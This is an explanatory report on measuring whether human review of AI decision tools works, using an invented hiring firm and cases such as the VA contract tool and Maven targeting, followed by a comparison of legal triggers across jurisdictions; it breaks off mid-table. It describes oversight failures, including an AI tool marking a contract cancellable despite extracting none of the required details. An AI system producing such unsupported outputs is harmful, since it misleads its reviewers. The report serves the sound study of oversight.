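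An assessor can connect the two measures by running the experiment on cases where one option is known to be better. The AI output favours the better option in some cases and the worse one in others. People's accuracy with AI is then:

accuracy with AI = a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂

Here *a* is how often the AI favours the better option in real use, c₁ is how often people choose well when it does, and c₂ is how often they choose well when it favours the worse option.

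Suppose managers pick the better of two candidates 70% of the time without AI. They do so 90% of the time when the AI favours that candidate and 50% when it favours the other. The choice shift is 20 points in either direction, so the firm cannot decide from the shift alone whether to keep using the AI. The managers' accuracy rises to 82% if the AI is right in 80% of cases, but falls to 66% if it is right in only 40%. With these figures, the AI helps if it is right more than half the time.

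The more managers trust the AI, the more often it has to be right for them to choose as well as they would alone. If they choose well 95% of the time when it is right but only 20% when it is wrong, it has to be right in two-thirds of cases. The firm should therefore test c₂ carefully, even if the AI rarely makes mistakes, because that is where excessive trust shows up.

Accuracy can stay the same while a process becomes less fair. The qualified candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were about equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the shortlist, but it gave candidates of one race a better chance of an interview. The firm should also compare how much the AI shifts choices for different groups of candidates, and check whether its mistakes repeatedly affect the same kind of person.

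Often nobody knows which option was better. The firm can then ask several people who know the job to read the 12 full applications, with plenty of time and no AI output, and agree on the strongest three. It then compares how often managers choose one of those three when they have the chatbot's profiles with how often they do so when they have only the applications and the usual amount of time. The panel may be wrong about who would do the job well, but if the profiles lead managers away from the candidates careful readers would choose, they have at least not given managers an accurate picture of the applicants.

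## Checking whether human review can still change the outcome

Organisations that use AI to prepare decisions often point out that a person reviews its output. In the invented firm, the recruiter can reject any of the 60 applications that pass the filter, and the manager can turn down all 12 candidates on the shortlist. These powers guard against the AI system's mistakes only if the reviewer would notice a mistake and could then correct it, and an assessor can test both conditions.

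### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to give four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a way to override the system, enough information to evaluate its output, real freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS also recommends training, enough time for each review, and expertise where the subject requires it.

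A recruiter could have all of this and still have no effect on the people the filter rejected, because their applications never reach her. The assessor should also ask whether reviewers can see the removed options. The next table gives a quick check for each requirement, with invented findings for the firm.

| What the reviewer needs | How to check | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Divide the hours available by the number of cases, and compare the result with how long a careful review takes | Three hours for 60 applications, or three minutes each, when a careful reading takes five |
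| The underlying evidence | Look in the log for how often the reviewer opens the original documents | The recruiter opened 35 of the 60 applications and judged the rest by their match scores |
| Skill | Have the reviewer judge some cases without AI, and compare the answers with those of an expert panel | The recruiter and the panel agree on 24 of 30 applications |
| Authority | Find past overrides, and ask whether they took effect and what happened to the people who made them | The recruiter's rejections take effect at once, and nobody has ever questioned one |
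| Sight of removed options | Ask the reviewer to retrieve an option that the AI system removed | The recruiter's screen lists only the 60 |

An explanation from the AI system is a poor substitute for the original documents. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case histories. When an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A note such as "strong analytical background" next to a match score could similarly reassure the recruiter without giving her anything to check.

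Reviewers may have authority on paper that they have little time or incentive to use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. An assessor may therefore learn more from the reviewers' targets than from the oversight policy.

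Human review is a weak check on a bias that the reviewer's employer shares, because even reviewers with time and authority may not want to correct it. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre involving 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

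### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations already record their reviewers' override rate, and RAND researchers have suggested watching it for signs of lost control. But the rate alone doesn't show whether review is working.

Suppose the firm also uses an AI system that recommends whether to pay or refuse each staff expense claim, and an accountant can override it. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and the accountant overrides 30, so the override rate is 3%.

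If all 30 overrides correct wrong recommendations, 20 errors remain. If the accountant instead picks 30 claims at random, the override rate is still 3%, but only about 1.5 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, because 5% of all recommendations are wrong. The other 28.5 turn correct recommendations into errors. Together with the 48.5 wrong recommendations that the accountant accepted, that makes 77 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the claims.

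The general formula is:

errors after review = errors before review + overrides × (1 − 2*h*)

Here *h* is the share of overrides that correct a wrong recommendation.

| Overrides that correct a wrong recommendation | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 20 |
| 80% | 3% | 32 |
| 50% | 3% | 50 |
| 5% (random choice) | 3% | 77 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The formula assumes that each decision has two possible outcomes and that all errors are equally bad. A firm that thinks refusing an honest claim is worse than paying a false one should count the two kinds of error separately.

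The firm can find *h* by having a colleague judge the 30 overridden claims again. The colleague judges blind, as in the sampling test, so the firm mixes in some claims where the accountant accepted the recommendation. If those claims are a random sample, the firm can also use them to estimate how many mistakes the accountant missed. For example, if 4 of 200 accepted recommendations turn out to be wrong, the estimate is about 19 errors among all 970, with a 95% range of about 7 to 45.

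Without these checks, a low override rate could mean either that reviewers defer to the system or that the system is rarely wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, says this raises questions about whether the officers were making their own judgements. That worry is reasonable, but if the system were wrong in 5% of cases and the officers caught every mistake, they would also follow it 95% of the time.

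If reviewers never see what a filter removed, they cannot override the removal. The override rate doesn't count these removals, so the firm still needs its sampling test.

### Planting known mistakes

When real mistakes are rare, a random sample of accepted recommendations will contain very few, and the colleague who rereads the sample may miss some of those. A seeded-error test avoids both problems because the assessor plants the mistakes and knows where they are.

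For the expense claims, the assessor might take old claims with an obvious answer and attach the wrong recommendation. One claim might list the same restaurant bill twice, with a recommendation to pay. Suppose the accountant catches 10 of 40 such claims, a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 41%. Someone who overrides 3% of claims at random would catch only one or two, so the accountant is doing better than chance. But even at the top of the interval, the accountant misses more than half of them.

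If the accountant catches real mistakes at the same rate, about 12 of the 50 wrong recommendations get corrected. The accountant made 30 overrides, so the other 18 must have changed correct recommendations. That leaves 56 errors after review, slightly more than the 50 before it. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate, so a seeded-error test should also include claims with correct recommendations and measure how often the reviewer overturns them.

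The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. An assessor who plants only duplicate bills won't learn whether the accountant notices inflated mileage. The best source of errors to plant is a list of mistakes the AI system has made. The number of planted errors also matters, because people may pay more attention when mistakes are common, and the EDPS notes that reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. Adding 40 errors to 1,000 claims that already contain 50 nearly doubles the error rate. Planting one error in every 100 claims would disturb the work less, but the test would then need 4,000 claims to include 40 errors.

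Hiring needs a different calculation because the recruiter rejects 80% of the applications she reviews. She would reject 32 of 40 planted applications even if she chose at random. The firm should count a planted application as caught only if her written reason mentions its flaw, such as a missing licence. It could plant two applications per vacancy, but reaching 40 would take 20 vacancies.

Preparing 40 realistic cases at half an hour each takes 20 hours, and reviewing them takes time away from real work. Testing whether training has helped takes more work, because detecting an improvement from 25% to 50% with the usual 80% power requires about 55 planted errors before the training and another 55 after it.

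Airports routinely run this kind of test. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one, so the test also trains them. It helps that missing a picture harms nobody.

Other planted errors can do damage. An invented applicant might take an interview slot from a real one, and a false recommendation to refuse a benefit could leave someone without money. The assessor should not run the test on live cases without a reliable way to withdraw every planted case before it takes effect. Old or invented cases in a separate exercise are safer, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

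Staff also deserve fair treatment. A firm can tell reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, without saying when, and agree in advance not to discipline anyone over the results. Blaming reviewers could also be inaccurate, because a low catch rate may be due to the three minutes the firm allows for each case. If the firm uses the results to rank employees, reviewers will start looking for planted cases and may overturn correct recommendations to be safe.

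### Cancelling contracts at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, used a language model in 2025 to look for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, wrote the tool for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it marked as "MUNCHABLE", and showed both to half a dozen experts, who all found the code flawed.

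The tool gave an older OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which usually contain summary information. The model had to extract details such as the contract's value, then judge whether the VA could do without the contract. The instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were available in public databases. It marked internet service for VA offices as cancellable because the service was several steps removed from patient care. In another case described in ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract but still marked the contract as cancellable. That contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts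 that staff use to move patients.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put these at the top of a list and the others below, so every contract stayed visible and VA staff could in principle have caught every mistake. But under this design, they had most of the work of protecting useful contracts. ProPublica found that the only corrections to the prompt based on earlier errors addressed cases where the model had marked too few contracts. Human reviewers were left to catch the contracts it had marked wrongly.

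The VA's press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said cancellations followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review" and that staff had corrected the wrong values. He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

The best evidence on how much time staff had comes from the weeks before the tool existed. One employee recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had under 11 hours to review them, get them approved and report on them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog's account of a report by the VA's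 inspector general. That would have given one person 38 seconds for each action, or about half an hour if 50 people had divided the work. Some offices did not finish, and a VA director told the inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

This evidence describes human review at the VA shortly before the AI tool arrived. It is less clear how long staff had to check the tool's own list, so we can't conclude that they had only hours to object to its choices.

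Accounts of the reviewers' authority also conflict. In early March, also before the tool was in use, the VA announced 585 contract cancellations and said the employees responsible for the contracts could stop any that would harm veterans, Fierce Healthcare reported. A later letter to the VA secretary, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, said the department had admitted that it initially disregarded those employees' feedback.

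The inspector general found that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions it examined, worth about $1.1 billion, according to Oliverio (2026) in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. The department had first reported $120.9 billion. The other 1,775 contract actions, 80% of the total, overstate how many contracts reviewers saved, because about 1,300 entries on one list were supply orders, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps, that had ended normally. The inspector general did suggest that officials may have considered terminating some of the 1,775 and decided to keep them, as Mordowanec (2026) reported in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*.

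The inspector general also found that the reviews generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts, according to Heckman's *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026). But rushed staff can follow those rules and still end the wrong contract.

These totals cover the whole cancellation effort, so they don't measure the AI tool's contribution. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts the tool had marked. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The VA might have cancelled some of these contracts without the tool. To measure the tool's influence, the department could have given some reviewers the contracts with the "munchable" labels and others the same contracts without the labels.

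### Choosing targets in the war on Iran

Reviewers' mistakes can do even more harm in war. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

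The strike and the system's use in the campaign are well established, but AI's role in choosing the school is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

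Amodei's statement about the final decision could be true whichever explanation is right. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who checked the recommendation against the same old records would have approved it, even with more time. If commanders ignored warnings, somebody had noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop the strike. If people relied too heavily on AI, they may have had the evidence and the authority but not used them.

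The pace of the strikes is alarming, but it isn't enough to judge the human review either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But 42 people, each working one 12-hour shift, could have given every target 30 minutes of review, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. To judge the review, investigators would need to know how many people checked each target, what they saw, how long they took, how many proposed targets they rejected, and whether those were the right ones to reject.

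### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Reviewers who rely on AI may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep their expertise through practice, and that AI takes over the practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. On this view, a better AI system can weaken oversight, because its reviewers do less of the work themselves.

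The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths, called polyps, in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

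| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

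The study compared two periods and had no control group of centres that never used AI, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a health AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if their skills were intact. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI arrived, which supports this doubt. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as earlier trials suggest, then a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection rates after AI arrived, both with and without its help.

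Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its prompts. The cause hardly matters to patients examined on those days, but it affects the choice of remedy, since inattention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study does not cover trainees, who might never learn to do the work without help.

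The findings are a good reason to measure reviewers' unaided performance, but they don't show that AI makes the whole process worse. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers when they worked with AI. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return, provided the AI system is reliable and doctors have a fallback when it fails. That argument is much weaker if the hospital's safety case depends on the same doctors catching the AI system's mistakes.

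An organisation should test its reviewers without AI before introducing the system and at regular intervals afterwards. Small declines are hard to detect. Finding a drop from 28% to 22% with the usual 80% power takes about 820 cases in each period, more than the Polish study had. The firm could have its recruiter judge 30 old applications without match scores every few months, but that would reveal only a very large decline.

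### Oversight that nobody has to measure

Some laws require human oversight of AI systems, but a law can require a reviewer without stating how many mistakes the reviewer must catch. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight works, and warns that without them oversight may become a formality. A United Nations panel of 40 experts reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says human oversight "is not operationalized as a measurable requirement". This is a brief finding in a broad review of the evidence, and it does not cover Maven because the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

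An organisation can set its own requirement in the meantime. The firm might require its accountant to catch at least half of the wrong recommendations on expense claims. It then has to allow for chance in the seeded-error test. An accountant who catches 20 of 40 planted errors has a catch rate of 50%, but the 95% range runs from 34% to 66%. The accountant would have to catch at least 27 for the whole range to be above half.

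## Deciding whether the law treats an AI filter as a decision

The 940 applicants whom the firm's AI filter rejected may want to know that software screened them, or to ask a person to review their applications. Whether they have a right to either depends largely on a law's *trigger*, the wording that determines when it applies. Some triggers require that a machine made the decision alone, while others require only that its output influenced a person's decision.

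Both kinds are hard to apply to a filter, because "the decision" could mean the manager's hire or each of the 940 rejections. To compare the laws, suppose the firm hires in each place.

### A score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company that only supplies scores might think Article 22 does not apply to it, because its customers make the decisions.

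SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took that position in a case that reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

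Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. On effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

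The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank generally couldn't explain the score to the applicant because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency could, but it would owe her no explanation because it hadn't made a decision. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22. A job applicant could similarly get no explanation from either an employer or its software vendor.

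Article 22 is a prohibition, and it applies even if nobody complains. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

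The ruling leaves open how much influence a score must have to meet the "strongly" test. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score that nearly always determines the outcome is an easy case, and the judges did not have to rule on whether the same applies when a low score leads to refusal 60% of the time. The legal consultancy Michalsons notes that the judges also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorises this kind of scoring.

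### Applying the ruling to the firm

The firm's position on the 940 applications is weaker than SCHUFA's. A bank employee could have looked at OQ's score and lent to her anyway, but nobody did anything with the applications after the filter removed them. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers.

Article 22 probably covers the 940 rejections. The firm could argue that the filter only prepared the manager's decision, but the CJEU rejected a similar argument about credit scores. The firm could also point out that a person set the cut-off at 60, but that person did not consider any applicant.

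The answer is less clear for the 48 people whom the recruiter rejected. She did not open 25 of the 60 applications and judged them by their match scores. Whether she "draws strongly" on the scores is a factual question that a choice-shift experiment could help answer. If she would have rejected nearly the same people without seeing the scores, the firm has a good defence.

The firm might also rely on the exception for contracts. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. That argument is harder to make for 1,000 applications, which one person could read in about two weeks. Even if it succeeded, the 940 applicants would still have a right to human intervention, so the firm would need a way to reopen their applications.

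### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so it matters much less who made the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Such systems are legal, but their developers must meet requirements, including on accuracy and risk. Organisations that use them must, among other duties, tell people about the AI and assign competent people to oversee it, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

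There is an exemption that looks, at first sight, as if it was written for upstream stages. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
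- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

Under the same article, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. A filter that scores applicants' suitability does this, so a vendor couldn't claim the exemption by describing the firm's filter as preparatory, even though people choose the shortlist and the new employee later.

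The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would rule out the exemption even without the profiling rule. The draft treats a task as preparatory if it supplies general information, such as references to the relevant law, but not if it produces a score or recommendation about a particular case. The Commission writes of job applications that "analysis that influences access to later stages operates de facto as filtering". Its examples of high-risk systems include a ranking tool whose recommendations recruiters are free to override.

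Adding a human reviewer would not help the vendor either, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Splitting the filter into one module that extracts skills and another that scores them also would not help, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

### Where the Commission draws the line

The draft guidelines also cover the firm's chatbot, which wrote the job requirements. If a recruiter decides what skills a job needs and AI only writes the description, the Commission considers the AI's work a narrow procedural task. If the AI produces the list of required skills from a general description of the job, the system is high-risk. The firm's chatbot is probably high-risk, because it listed database experience as a requirement when the manager had said only that it "would be nice".

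The chatbot's profiles of the 12 shortlisted candidates are harder to classify. Software that shows an unaltered employment history may fall outside the hiring category, but software that assesses a candidate's merit is within it, even if it only "appreciably influences" the decision. A profile that says a candidate "adapts quickly to new environments" is probably assessing merit, while one that says the candidate "worked at three firms in five years" only reports employment history.

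A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can't necessarily avoid the rules by ruling out hiring in its terms of service. The European Commission would still treat hiring as an intended use if the company's marketing encouraged it. A firm that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use may also take on the developer's duties. An employer whose recruiter pastes notes into a chatbot is unlikely to have planned for those duties.

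Two of the Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. It exempts AI that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but a tool is high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and it shortlists matching profiles. Recruiters also search databases by entering criteria, and in both cases people who don't match are left out of the results. The difference may be that the tool judges how well someone matches, while the database looks for exact terms, but many modern search tools do both.

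The guidelines are also still a draft. The AI Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published the draft only on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. Even the final version will not bind the courts, although regulators are likely to use it as a starting point.

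### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

The AI Act's duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule. A system already on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old filter outside these rules for years, and vendors will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

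The same regulation still requires vendors that claim the exemption to document their reasoning before selling the system and to register it in a public EU database, though they now have to provide less information. Without these rules, a vendor could decide privately that its filter was preparatory, and regulators might never learn that the filter existed.

The regulation also makes it easier to compare how a filter treats different groups. Employers have often lacked a clear legal basis for using data such as ethnicity to look for bias. The regulation allows organisations that use AI to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

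### How California narrowed its definition

What California's privacy rules cover can depend on one verb. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) covered technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The last phrase included scores that a person uses as a key factor in a decision, so it could have covered the recruiter's use of match scores as well as the filter's rejections.

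The agency dropped "facilitate" in May 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the final rules as covering technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". To "substantially replace" it means to use the output "to make a decision without human involvement". A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

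The California Privacy Protection Agency projected that the changes would cut the cost of the automated-decision rules to businesses by 83%, Privacy World (2025) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom had welcomed the plan to narrow the rules. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the agency's board chair, Jennifer Urban, praised the staff's work but said the changes favoured business more than the board had asked. "We've really cut to the bone", she said. The agency also stopped requiring businesses to evaluate, as part of their risk assessments, the need for human involvement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

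Whether the narrower rules cover the filter depends on what counts as a decision. If the decision is whom to hire, they may not, because the manager interviews the candidates and can reject them all. If each rejection is a decision, the rules probably cover the 940 rejections, because nobody who could interpret or change the output was involved in them. The second reading fits the rules' wording better, since hiring decisions include decisions not to hire. Under that reading, the rules probably don't cover the recruiter's choices among the 60, provided she considers more than the scores. The 25 applications she never opened could be a problem for the firm, because she may have relied on their scores alone.

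The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* page, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part requires businesses to tell people before using the technology and to answer questions about how they used it. People can usually opt out, but CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* lists hiring among the exceptions. A job applicant may therefore be told that a filter will screen them but be unable to opt out.

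California's separate civil-rights rules for employers kept the wider approach. They cover computational processes that make or "facilitate" employment decisions, and prohibit their discriminatory use. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the privacy rules do not replace them. An employer whose software falls outside the privacy rules because a person reviews its output could still be liable if the software discriminates.

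### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that made consequential decisions, such as whom to hire, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. The law defined a substantial factor as AI output that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering its outcome. This would have covered the filter, because removing someone's application can change whether they get the job.

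The law never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, it drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

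The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. According to a summary by Particle News, this means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision by, for example, constraining, ranking or scoring. The filter constrained the decision by preventing the recruiter and the manager from choosing any of the 940, so the law should cover it even if both of them used excellent judgement.

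Colorado saved businesses more work by reducing the duties. The 2024 law would have required risk management programmes, while the replacement concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The new law also drops the concept of "algorithmic discrimination", the law firm Alston & Bird reports, but it removes the old law's exemption for small businesses that use AI. The attorney general still has to clarify some definitions, so what counts as "materially influence" could change.

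### New York City's audit law and its enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers AI hiring tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law counts screening candidates as an employment decision, so an employer couldn't argue that only the final hire counts. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

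The city's detailed rules then narrowed "substantially assist". A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The firm's filter meets this test because it removed 940 people based on its scores alone. But the law wouldn't cover a recruiter's use of the same score as one of several equally important factors, and outsiders can't see how much weight she gave it.

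This makes the law hard to enforce. Researchers who checked the websites of 391 employers in 2024 found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer may have no such tool or may have concluded that its tool didn't qualify. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

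### Lawsuits under older American laws

Under the federal discrimination law theory of *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether a person or a machine applies it. Removing 940 applications clearly counts as selection. It is less clear whether an applicant can also sue the vendor.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says it only supplies tools, while its customers set the criteria and control hiring.

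In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She wrote that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not merely applying employers' criteria. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claims. Workday objected that the applicants and employers differed too much, but she considered the effect of its recommendation system a question common to all the applicants. She did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates.

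Another lawsuit does not depend on proving bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law written for credit agencies. The law covers certain reports about a person that an employer uses or is expected to use in hiring. An employer must tell applicants that it will obtain such a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants can then dispute errors.

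Eightfold says it does not scrape social media and works with data that candidates share or its customers provide. If it only processes applications on an employer's behalf, it looks less like a credit agency that gathers information and sells reports. But if the applicants' theory is right, it won't matter how carefully a recruiter reviewed the scores, because the law regulates the report and not just the decision. Of all the laws discussed here, this one would come closest to giving the 940 what OQ wanted from SCHUFA, a chance to see and correct the information used against them.

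### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions by the federal government. This includes software that only helps an official, but the directive doesn't apply to private employers such as the firm. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. That rule would protect people whom a filter had already removed only if the department also counted each removal as a decision.

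The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's approach after leaving the EU but rewrote the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Approving whatever the software recommends would not count as meaningful involvement, and nobody was involved at all in rejecting the 940. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, so it is less certain how they would treat scores that a recruiter relies on heavily.

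Under the Act, companies also no longer need one of the EU's three exceptions to automate most significant decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The firm could therefore keep its filter in the UK, but it would have to tell rejected applicants how to challenge the result.

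### Wide triggers, narrow triggers and their costs

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover removing the 940? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
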